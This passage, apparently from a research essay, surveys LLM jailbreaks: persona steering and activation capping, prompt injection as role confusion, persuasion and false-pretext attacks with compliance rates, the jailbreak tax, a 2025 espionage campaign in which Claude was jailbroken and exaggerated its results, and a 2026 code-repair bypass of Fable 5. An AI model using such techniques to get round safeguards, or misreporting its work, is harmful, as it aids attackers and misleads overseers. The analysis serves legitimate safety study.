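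The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end, but near the middle on the other major directions. The researchers then defined an "assistant axis", which runs from the average of the characters the models fully adopted to the default assistant.

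Much of this structure existed before the models were trained as chatbots. In Gemma 2 27B, the only one of the three models whose raw version was also public, the main directions were nearly identical in the raw and chatbot versions. When the researchers pushed raw models toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants. The assistant character could therefore draw on professional characters the models had already learned, which made it less blank than nostalgebraist's title suggests.

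Moving a finished chatbot's internal activity along the axis changed how firmly it kept to its role as an assistant. Qwen 3 32B normally still said it was a language model from Alibaba when told to act as an economist. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and when they pushed it further, its writing became mystical. When they pushed models toward the assistant end, persona jailbreaks produced fewer harmful answers, often because the model steered the question in a harmless direction without refusing. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal activity and saw the behaviour change as a result.

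They turned the finding into a defence called activation capping. If h is the model's internal activity, v the direction of the assistant axis and τ a chosen minimum, the update is

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies toward the assistant end. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the update adds 2v, which raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already 6, nothing changes. On the two models that Lu and colleagues tested this way, capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. However, the attackers had not adapted their prompts to the defence.

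Lu and colleagues concluded that later training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near that region when users wanted help with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed painful emotions or pressed the models about their own nature, even though no user was attempting a jailbreak.

These results count against the strongest version of the one-character view, at least for the open models tested, and they don't fit the simple odds calculation very well either. The latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. Lu and colleagues inferred that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. In the 999-to-1 example, by contrast, evidence accumulates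 steadily and the starting point of each turn matters a great deal. Their inference is not decisive, because each message is a response to the earlier conversation.

The map gives little support to the Waluigi conjecture. The far end of the axis holds hermits, bards and ghosts, many of them harmless. If training had placed an evil twin next to the assistant, we might expect the main alternative to be a malicious assistant instead. A demon and an angel were about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant's region makes bad behaviour possible, but how the model then behaves depends heavily on which character takes over. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not compare how easily each character appeared before and after safety training.

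### How a model tells who is speaking

A chatbot's software uses special markers to show whether text comes from the developer, the user, the model itself, or outside material such as a web page. If models relied on these markers, a user's words could do little to change who the model takes the assistant to be, and models would not mistake text from a web page for the user's.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models rely on these markers. They placed each of several neutral web passages inside every type of marker, then trained a detector to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the wording of each passage stayed the same, the detector could learn only the effect of the markers.

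In real conversations, the detector responded strongly to style. When text was written the way users write but the markers labelled it as outside material, the detector still classified it as the user's 76% to 88% of the time, and as outside material no more than 20% of the time. The result held across four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Even a plain statement about who had written a passage could shift the detector's reading.

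This confusion about who was speaking also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI assistant leak a private file through an instruction hidden in a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the instruction registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% when it registered most strongly. In a separate jailbreak test, text that imitated a more trusted speaker succeeded 61% of the time. Rewording the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument reduced the success rate to 10%.

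This helps with the difficulty in the two-speaker example. The markers only weakly separate the two speakers, and a model judges who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, so the user's sentences can affect who seems to be speaking. This also connects jailbreaks with prompt injection, although the two have different victims.

Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise known attacks, and that lasting protection requires a model to represent the true source of each piece of text. Their measurements give good reason to try this, but do not show that it would stop role-play attacks in general, since a user can openly ask the model to play a villain without pretending to be anyone else.

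## Persuasion and false pretexts

A user can also lie about who they are, without trying to change the chatbot's character. They might claim to be a nurse asking about poisons, or a security tester with permission to break into a network. Security professionals call this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past a safeguard. Jailbreakers use many of its classic methods on models. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, lists appeals to real or invented authorities, praise, reminders of past cooperation, false urgency and threats. Another method is to start with a harmless request and escalate gradually.

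False pretexts and role-play are not sharply separated. A hacker who got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT called the method social engineering, according to GZERO Media's *An explosive ChatGPT hack*, though the pretext was a game in a fantasy world. In a plain pretext, the user makes a false claim about the real world and the model answers without playing a character.

### The AI-box experiments

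Alignment writers considered persuasion early, but they mostly imagined the AI persuading people. In 2002, Yudkowsky argued with people who wanted to keep a powerful AI in sealed hardware, where it could communicate only by text with its programmers. He thought an AI much smarter than a person would talk the programmers into releasing it. His opponents replied that they could always say no. He offered to play the AI himself, in a private chat lasting at least two hours, against a gatekeeper who had resolved not to let him out. If he failed, he would pay $10, or $20 in the second game.

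Yudkowsky won both games, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, and the players kept their conversations secret. The rules he then wrote barred the AI player from offering real rewards, and it did not count if the gatekeeper was tricked into typing the words of release by accident. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* reports that he played three later games and lost two.

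When a user tries to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, the chatbot is in the position of the human gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. Under one of the experiment's rules, if the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, such as a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out. A chatbot often has to rely on the user's account in a similar way. The gatekeeper's job was easier in other respects. A gatekeeper lost nothing by refusing everything, which isn't true of a chatbot. The gatekeeper also faced only one conversation, whereas a jailbreaker can keep starting new ones.

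The methods used in AI box games and chatbot jailbreaking also overlap. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player's account of later games, warns gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for the AI and not to play against friends, who can tailor their arguments. But the gatekeepers were human, so although the games gave some reason to think that conversation can defeat a firm intention to refuse, they gave no reason to expect the same problem in a machine trained to refuse.

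### Weaknesses that a model could inherit

Wei Dai came closer in two December 2018 posts, both listed on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. He noted that machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples and unfamiliar inputs, and saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He thought an AI sincerely trying to help might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive, and that other AIs might manipulate people deliberately.

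Dai thought attackers would have the advantage. Someone who wants to manipulate a person can easily measure success by checking whether the person now holds the desired view, so an AI could learn to manipulate people through practice. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knew how to specify the difference. This describes jailbreaking with false pretexts very well, except that the human is manipulating the AI. A jailbreaker sees at once whether the chatbot complied, while the developer has to distinguish a false explanation from a true one that may use the same words.

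One commenter thought people were safer than this analogy suggested, because explicit reasoning should let them notice attempts to exploit them. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would protect people from a stronger attacker, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where it had already failed. Developers later hoped that reasoning before answering would similarly help models notice attempts to exploit them.

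In his writing and in related work, the target was still the human mind. A comment under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* raises the problem that a well-meaning AI might have to ask its user many questions, which could themselves corrupt the user.

In October 2016, two years before Dai's posts, Christiano extended the argument from people to models. He wrote that human judgment goes badly wrong on many inputs, whether because of trickery, threats or something stranger, and that an agent trained to imitate people or win their approval seems to inherit the flaw. An input that makes people behave badly would make a competent imitator do the same.

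Christiano's argument comes closest in the earlier writing to anticipating persuasion attacks. It describes the mechanism and covers both stages of a chatbot's training, since the model first learns to imitate human text and then, through RLHF, to seek human approval. It could also have been wrong, because imitators might have learned people's knowledge without their susceptibility to flattery. Christiano was worried about an AI that searches hard for whatever earns human approval and so finds where human judgment fails. He did not say that customers would exploit a chatbot's susceptibility to flattery to get forbidden help.

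Christiano's remedy was security amplification, which he hoped would make bad inputs steadily harder to find. *Universality and Security Amplification* describes a group of cooperating copies of one person, or of a model trained to act like that person. A clever argument might convince a copy to sabotage the group, and adding more copies would not help, because the same argument would convince them all. He therefore proposed breaking each message into pieces so small that no copy ever reads the whole argument.

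He measured how complex a message Q is by

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that someone choosing questions at random, without malice, would produce Q. If the simplest message that can corrupt one copy is more complex than any piece a copy has to read, the group is harder to corrupt than its members. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random messages would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and quite unsafe at 10^30. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an explanation of his wider programme, translates this range into about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English.

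The scheme has serious drawbacks. A group whose members never see a whole sentence would translate badly, and someone eventually has to judge whether an argument is sound. Christiano later acknowledged that his main method for dividing up the work could not succeed on its own.

Christiano defines an attack as a series of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. This definition also excludes jailbreaks that work by persuasion, because a chatbot persuaded to give a criminal a recipe fails by cooperating too much.

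### Forty techniques in 2024

Early jailbreak research paid more attention to fictional scenarios and strings of odd characters than to ordinary persuasion. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and other fields. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite a blunt harmful request using any of these techniques, for example by adding an expert's endorsement or a sad story.

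The researchers began with 42 harmful requests in 14 categories and wrote 20 versions of each request for each technique, or 33,600 prompts in all. GPT-3.5 refused every plain request but answered many of the rewritten ones. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most successful techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats did relatively badly. No technique was best in every category. Logical argument worked well for requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where an appeal to negative emotions did better.

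In a second experiment, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked and used it on 50 new requests. Each trial went through all 40 techniques, and they allowed up to ten trials. They counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores.

| Model | Requests answered within 3 trials | Within 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
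| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% |
| Claude 1 and Claude 2 | 0% | not given |

Ten trials use up to 400 prompts per request. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.6% per prompt would be enough to get answers to more than 90% of requests. But the number of attempts does not explain everything. PAIR, given about as many prompts as three trials, succeeded on 54% of requests with GPT-4.

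Zeng and colleagues suggested that stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. The evidence for this is thin. After three trials, GPT-4 had answered 44 of the 50 requests and GPT-3.5 had answered 43, and after ten trials GPT-3.5 had answered one more than GPT-4.

The researchers tried seven common defences, which did little. Many of them change or delete parts of a prompt, on the theory that attacks are fragile, but a persuasive paragraph is still persuasive when reworded. The best defence for GPT-4 was to paraphrase the prompt, and 60% of the requests still succeeded against it.

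The design doesn't show how much of the effect is due to persuasion, because the rewriting often changed the request itself. In one example, a blunt question about explosives became a lament about the damage they cause, followed by a request for a high-level description of the chemistry. A model might answer this because the request seems milder, even if the lament has no effect.

### Matched prompts in 2025 and 2026

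*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) handled this better by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose seven principles of influence the study tested. In the authority pair, the user says that someone has assured them the model will help. That person is a world-famous AI developer in the persuasive prompt and a man who knows nothing about AI in the control.

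The researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They ran each version of the prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in total. The model complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of those that used persuasion.

In a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked the models for help making six regulated substances, including a steroid and an opioid. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table shows compliance without and then with each principle.

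| Principle | Insult (2025) | Lidocaine (2025) | Regulated substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
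| Social proof (others do it) | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

In the 2025 controls, which used no persuasion, GPT-4o mini's compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, depending on the harmless words around it. The model was evidently very sensitive to wording of every kind, so the large effects of particular principles may be due in large part to the sentences used to express them. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell from 39 percentage points to 28. They warned against treating the results as a ranking of the principles.

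The 2026 figures are more reliable, since the effect was in the expected direction for all 21 combinations of model and principle and significant for 19. But the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, and persuasion is presumably less effective when a model refuses firmly.

Commitment had the largest effect in 2026. In the 2025 version, the user first asks the model to call them a bozo, and then a jerk. Together the requests are eight words long, fewer than the ten at the safe end of Christiano's range. But he was estimating what it would take to corrupt a careful person, and an insult is a trivial failure. A simpler explanation for commitment than a wish to be consistent is that the conversation now contains an example of compliance, which makes another more likely. Similarly, an early refusal made ChatGPT harder for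 Willison to trick.

### Imitation or deference

Researchers offer two main explanations for these results. Models may have learned from human text that people usually agree to requests from experts or relatives, or training with human feedback may have made them deferential because raters prefer polite and cooperative answers. Meincke and colleagues think both contribute, which matches Christiano's remark about imitation and approval.

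Some of the 2026 prompts encourage the model to imitate a character. In one, the model plays a chemistry student, and the person asking for the recipe is either a stranger or Marie Curie, who died in 1934. The model is very unlikely to have taken this for a genuine credential. Its answer seems better explained as a guess about what a student would do if Curie asked, as the simulator view predicts. The prompt is therefore weaker evidence about whether a false credential would deceive a model speaking as itself.

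The 2025 effects are harder to explain by imitation alone because they were about ten times as large as typical effects in social-science experiments on people. A model that copied human behaviour faithfully should give in about as often as people do, unless written text exaggerates how readily people give in. Training that rewards agreeable answers could explain the excess.

Zeng and colleagues noted that Claude's developer had replaced some human feedback with AI feedback, and suggested this might explain why persuasion failed on Claude. If so, that would support the deference explanation. However, early Claude models also resisted the other attacks in that comparison, including strings of gibberish with no social content, so their resistance was not specific to persuasion. Persuasion also affected a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 2026.

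Meincke and colleagues tested only finished chatbots. A better test would give the same pairs of prompts to a raw language model and to the chatbot made from it. If the raw model is already more likely to produce a compliant reply when Curie is asking, RLHF did not create the effect. For now, imitation seems to better explain why social cues matter at all, while later training probably strongly affects how much they matter.

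Reasoning has helped less than Dai's commenter might have hoped. The 2026 models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a user was trying to "butter me up". Persuasion had less effect than in 2025, but the models and requests had also changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

### A purpose the model cannot check

Developers want models to consider what users reveal about themselves. A pharmacist who asks about lethal doses, for example, should usually get a fuller answer than an anonymous teenager. But anyone can claim to be a pharmacist. Hackers in a 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that they were doing defensive security testing.

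Bayes' rule shows how such a claim loses its value. For a user who says they are a defender,

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | defender) / P(claim | attacker).

Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers ask a chatbot to write code that exploits a known software flaw. The odds that a given user is a defender are 99 to 1. If half of the defenders mention their job and only one attacker falsely claims the same job, the odds among those who make the claim rise to 495 to 1. Once attackers learn that the lie works, all ten tell it, and the odds fall to 49.5 to 1, which makes the claim mild evidence that the user is an attacker. If all the defenders then state their job, the odds return to 99 to 1 and the claim carries no information.

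Whether the chatbot should then answer depends on the stakes. With 99 defenders for every attacker, answering does more good than harm if one attacker can do less than 99 times as much damage as the answer is worth to one defender. A recipe for lidocaine easily meets that condition, but instructions for attacking hospital computers may not. A more intelligent model would face the same odds, because the conversation doesn't contain the information needed to tell attackers from defenders.

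This limits what adversarial training can achieve against pretexts. A model can learn to disregard flattery or a fake deadline, since neither affects whether a request is safe, but it cannot learn to tell a true statement of purpose from an identical false one. If training makes it distrust all such statements, it will also refuse honest professionals.

### Checking identity outside the conversation

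AI companies have responded in computer security by moving part of the decision out of the chat. Their ordinary models are strict with everyone, and people who prove who they are get fewer refusals. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

- **Default.** GPT-5.5 has its standard safeguards.
- **Trusted access.** Vetted defenders use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malicious software.
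- **GPT-5.5-Cyber.** A smaller group gets a more permissive model for authorised break-in tests, with stronger checks and monitoring.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the model writes the exploit in response to the same prompt. The user then asks to run it against a live website. Trusted access is not enough for this request, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on a test service. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The account supplies the user's credentials, so the prompt contains none for the model to evaluate.

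Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes a similar scheme, also with three levels. The company's generally available models block most security work because the ability to find and fix a flaw also helps someone exploit it. Anthropic acknowledges that this blocks some innocent programming too and says it is trying to reduce such mistakes.

Governments can impose checks too. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, two weeks after a US order had led Anthropic to withdraw two new models (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called the limit temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

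Talking your way past an identity check is much harder than talking your way past a chatbot, but the check doesn't prevent all misuse. An attacker can steal an approved account, which is why OpenAI requires members to use logins that resist phishing. A vetted employee can misuse their access, so the company still blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. An applicant can also lie to the staff who review applications. This makes a human the gatekeeper again, though one who has time to check documents and can withdraw access later.

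The approach suits computer security because defenders usually have employers who can confirm which systems they are responsible for. It is less practical for a worried parent asking about poisons or a novelist researching a murder. They have no comparable credential, and many people would not want to identify themselves to ask such a question, so the chatbot still has to decide based on what they type.

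## How much harm jailbreaks have done

The harm from a jailbreak depends on what the chatbot's answer lets the user do. Alignment writers of the 2010s often worried about a single irreversible failure, such as an AI permanently taking control from people. No publicly known jailbreak has caused anything comparable. The record is probably incomplete, because criminals who got useful help from a chatbot have good reason to hide it, but a disaster on the scale these writers feared would be hard to miss.

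The early jailbreaks were mostly low-stakes failures in Christiano's sense. They produced insults, conspiracy theories and instructions that a patient person could find online. Researchers soon asked whether the answers jailbreaks produced were useful.

### Whether the answers were useful

One early paper reported that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and it printed the start of an answer about making a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and read the full answers. The answers were mostly empty or incoherent, and the ones about bombs contained nothing anyone could act on.

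Many studies had counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the chatbot refused, and how specific and convincing its answer was. With the last two ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a response that agrees to help but then gives nonsense. An answer rated 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375, the average of the two ratings.

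To check the method, five people rated 1,361 answers for how much each would help an attacker. Counting every non-refusal as a success gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings, nearly half the scale. The new score was off by only 0.01 on average. Shah and colleagues had judged their persona attacks by asking whether an answer contained harmful information of a given kind, and scores from that method were 0.23 too high.

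Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests. Most jailbreaks scored poorly, and the best single method averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o. But when they took the best of the 37 answers to each request, the average rose to 0.95. An attacker who tries every jailbreak can therefore get a good answer, if they can recognise it. A beginner may find that difficult, because they have no easy way to tell a recipe that works from one that only looks plausible.

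Even a perfect score does not imply much danger. The researchers chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. The judge rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it works. It may also be generous, since the version of its instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes the advice to "err on the side of giving higher scores".

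### The jailbreak tax

Some answers were poor because the jailbreak itself had made the model less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this by applying their 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without one, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The methods that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

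Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without asking anyone to grade a bomb recipe. They instructed or trained models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers against the correct ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used its existing refusals, and reworded school arithmetic so that it sounded dangerous, for example by adding bombs instead of plain numbers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

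(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "before" refers to the model without the added refusals, and "after" counts only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally solves 50 problems in 100 and solves only 4 in 100 when jailbroken, the tax is 92%.

That was the largest loss measured in mathematics, and it came from methods in which a second model rewrites the request. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliance barely reduced the model's ability. Attacks that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in how much of that ability they preserved.

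PAIR, one of the rewriting methods, was among the best in the first study and among the worst in the second. The studies' different measures probably explain much of the gap. PAIR keeps rewriting a request until a judge rates the answer highly, which suits a score based on how specific and convincing the answer looks. An arithmetic answer with one wrong number is wrong however convincing it looks. Making a dangerous chemical may be more like arithmetic in this respect.

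Jailbreaks reduce a model's performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports how 28 jailbreaks affected Anthropic's models on five sets of biology questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. One reason stronger models lose less is that they can decode elaborate ciphers that weaker models can't.

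UK AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. In a separate test on 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Anthropic's researchers concluded that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less useful.

These figures have limitations. The biology questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40%, so a jailbroken model may still do much worse on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

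### Two explanations for the low stakes

Jailbreaks may have done little harm because the models were weak. A jailbreak can only unlock what a model can already do, and the models of 2022 could do little that a search engine couldn't. If this is right, jailbreaks become more dangerous as models improve, and the harm done in the early years is a poor guide to the harm possible later.

The other explanation is that text changes little by itself. Someone planning an attack also needs materials, money, skill and time without being caught, and a chatbot supplies none of these directly. A simplified version of the argument is

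P(attack succeeds) = P(good instructions) × P(everything else | good instructions).

Suppose a jailbreak raises the first probability from 20% to 90%, and the second is 1%. The chance of success rises from 0.2% to 0.9%, and better instructions can never raise it above 1%. The increase could still matter a great deal if many people tried or if one success could kill thousands.

The two explanations differ on whether AI also raises the second probability. A model that helps a beginner work out why an experiment failed supplies some of the missing skill. In computer crime, a model that can run programs may do most of the work itself. The second explanation is therefore much stronger for building a bomb, where somebody has to obtain and handle the materials, than for breaking into a computer network.

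Anthropic acted on the first explanation in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added them as a precaution rather than in response to an attack. The company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out. The protections included the classifiers it had developed against universal jailbreaks.

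### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into computer networks. The hackers jailbroke Claude under a false pretext, claiming to work for a legitimate security company and to be testing its clients' defences. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent individually. Claude took actions in the operation as well as writing answers.

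ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reports that AI agents carried out 80% to 90% of each operation. People stepped in for only four to six important decisions per intrusion. Anthropic said the group had targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

This is the clearest publicly known case of a jailbreak contributing to serious harm, and it supports the view that jailbreaks become more dangerous as models become more capable. The chatbots of 2022 could not have run such an operation, even if jailbroken. But the hackers supplied a good deal themselves, including the choice of targets and a system for directing Claude, and Claude mostly used existing hacking tools. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details, so the hackers had to check its work. A state that already employs skilled hackers could have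 attacked the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly or with more people.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The jailbreak that drew the most drastic official response so far had done no known harm. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which it considered better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

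Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review the researchers' report, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same method to look for flaws.

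On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the order, and its reasons emerged piecemeal:

- **Foreign military use.** According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.
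- **A failed safeguard.** Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, as CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported.
- **A refusal to act.** David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said they had not raised this in discussions of the jailbreak.
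- **Time to prepare.** An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to.

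Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, had revealed only minor flaws, and gave access to nothing special. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all releases of leading models. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

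Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the same material, and several found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but an open letter signed by about 100 security professionals made much the same point about what other models could do.

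Moussouris denied that this was a bypass at all, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse for defenders, while attackers would still have foreign and freely available models.

Officials focused on how quickly a safeguard had failed on a model with dangerous abilities, which was a fair reason to worry about what the next jailbreak might release. Anthropic and Moussouris looked instead at what this jailbreak had released, which was very little. On the published evidence, their case against withdrawing the model is stronger, because an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5. The order's secrecy makes it hard to know whether officials had better evidence, for example about access from China.

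### How access returned

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

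Moussouris had predicted this drawback. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so must defend themselves with a model that now stops more often. The 99% figure applies only to the method in the report, and as with earlier patches, a user might find a similar request that the new classifier doesn't recognise.

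The episode shows why the number of jailbreaks is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. A jailbreak may therefore produce only a harmless answer, as Anthropic said happened in the Amazon case.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company has begun to draft a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. It has four criteria:

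- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could learn the method

The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion and, after newspapers described it, high on the last. The first criterion largely determines how much harm a jailbreak can add, because even a method that everyone knows poses little threat if it gives attackers only what they already have.

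### Open models and resold access in autumn 2026

Attackers often don't need a jailbreak. In a forecast of cyber threats up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected most threat groups to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It thought AI would make intrusions more frequent and more damaging, mainly by improving known methods.

Events in autumn 2026 fit this forecast well. In November, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used known methods, and the agency said ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

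These routes pose different problems from jailbreaking. An attacker can download an open model and run it privately, where no company can monitor the conversation or close an account. The attacker can also train away its refusals, as Qi and colleagues did. Better refusals in Claude or ChatGPT don't prevent this, and may push more attackers toward open models.

Resold access hides who is using a commercial model and makes losing an account less of a setback. The model's refusals still apply, so a buyer may also need a jailbreak, unless the company has approved the account's owner for fewer restrictions. It is unclear how many of the autumn's attackers jailbroke the models they used, so the rise is only weak evidence that jailbreaks help attackers, though it is good evidence that AI does.

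### Misuse and misalignment

In all these cases, a person chose the victim and used the model to help, which researchers call misuse. Most earlier alignment writing was about accidents and about misalignment, in which the AI itself pursues something its developers did not intend.

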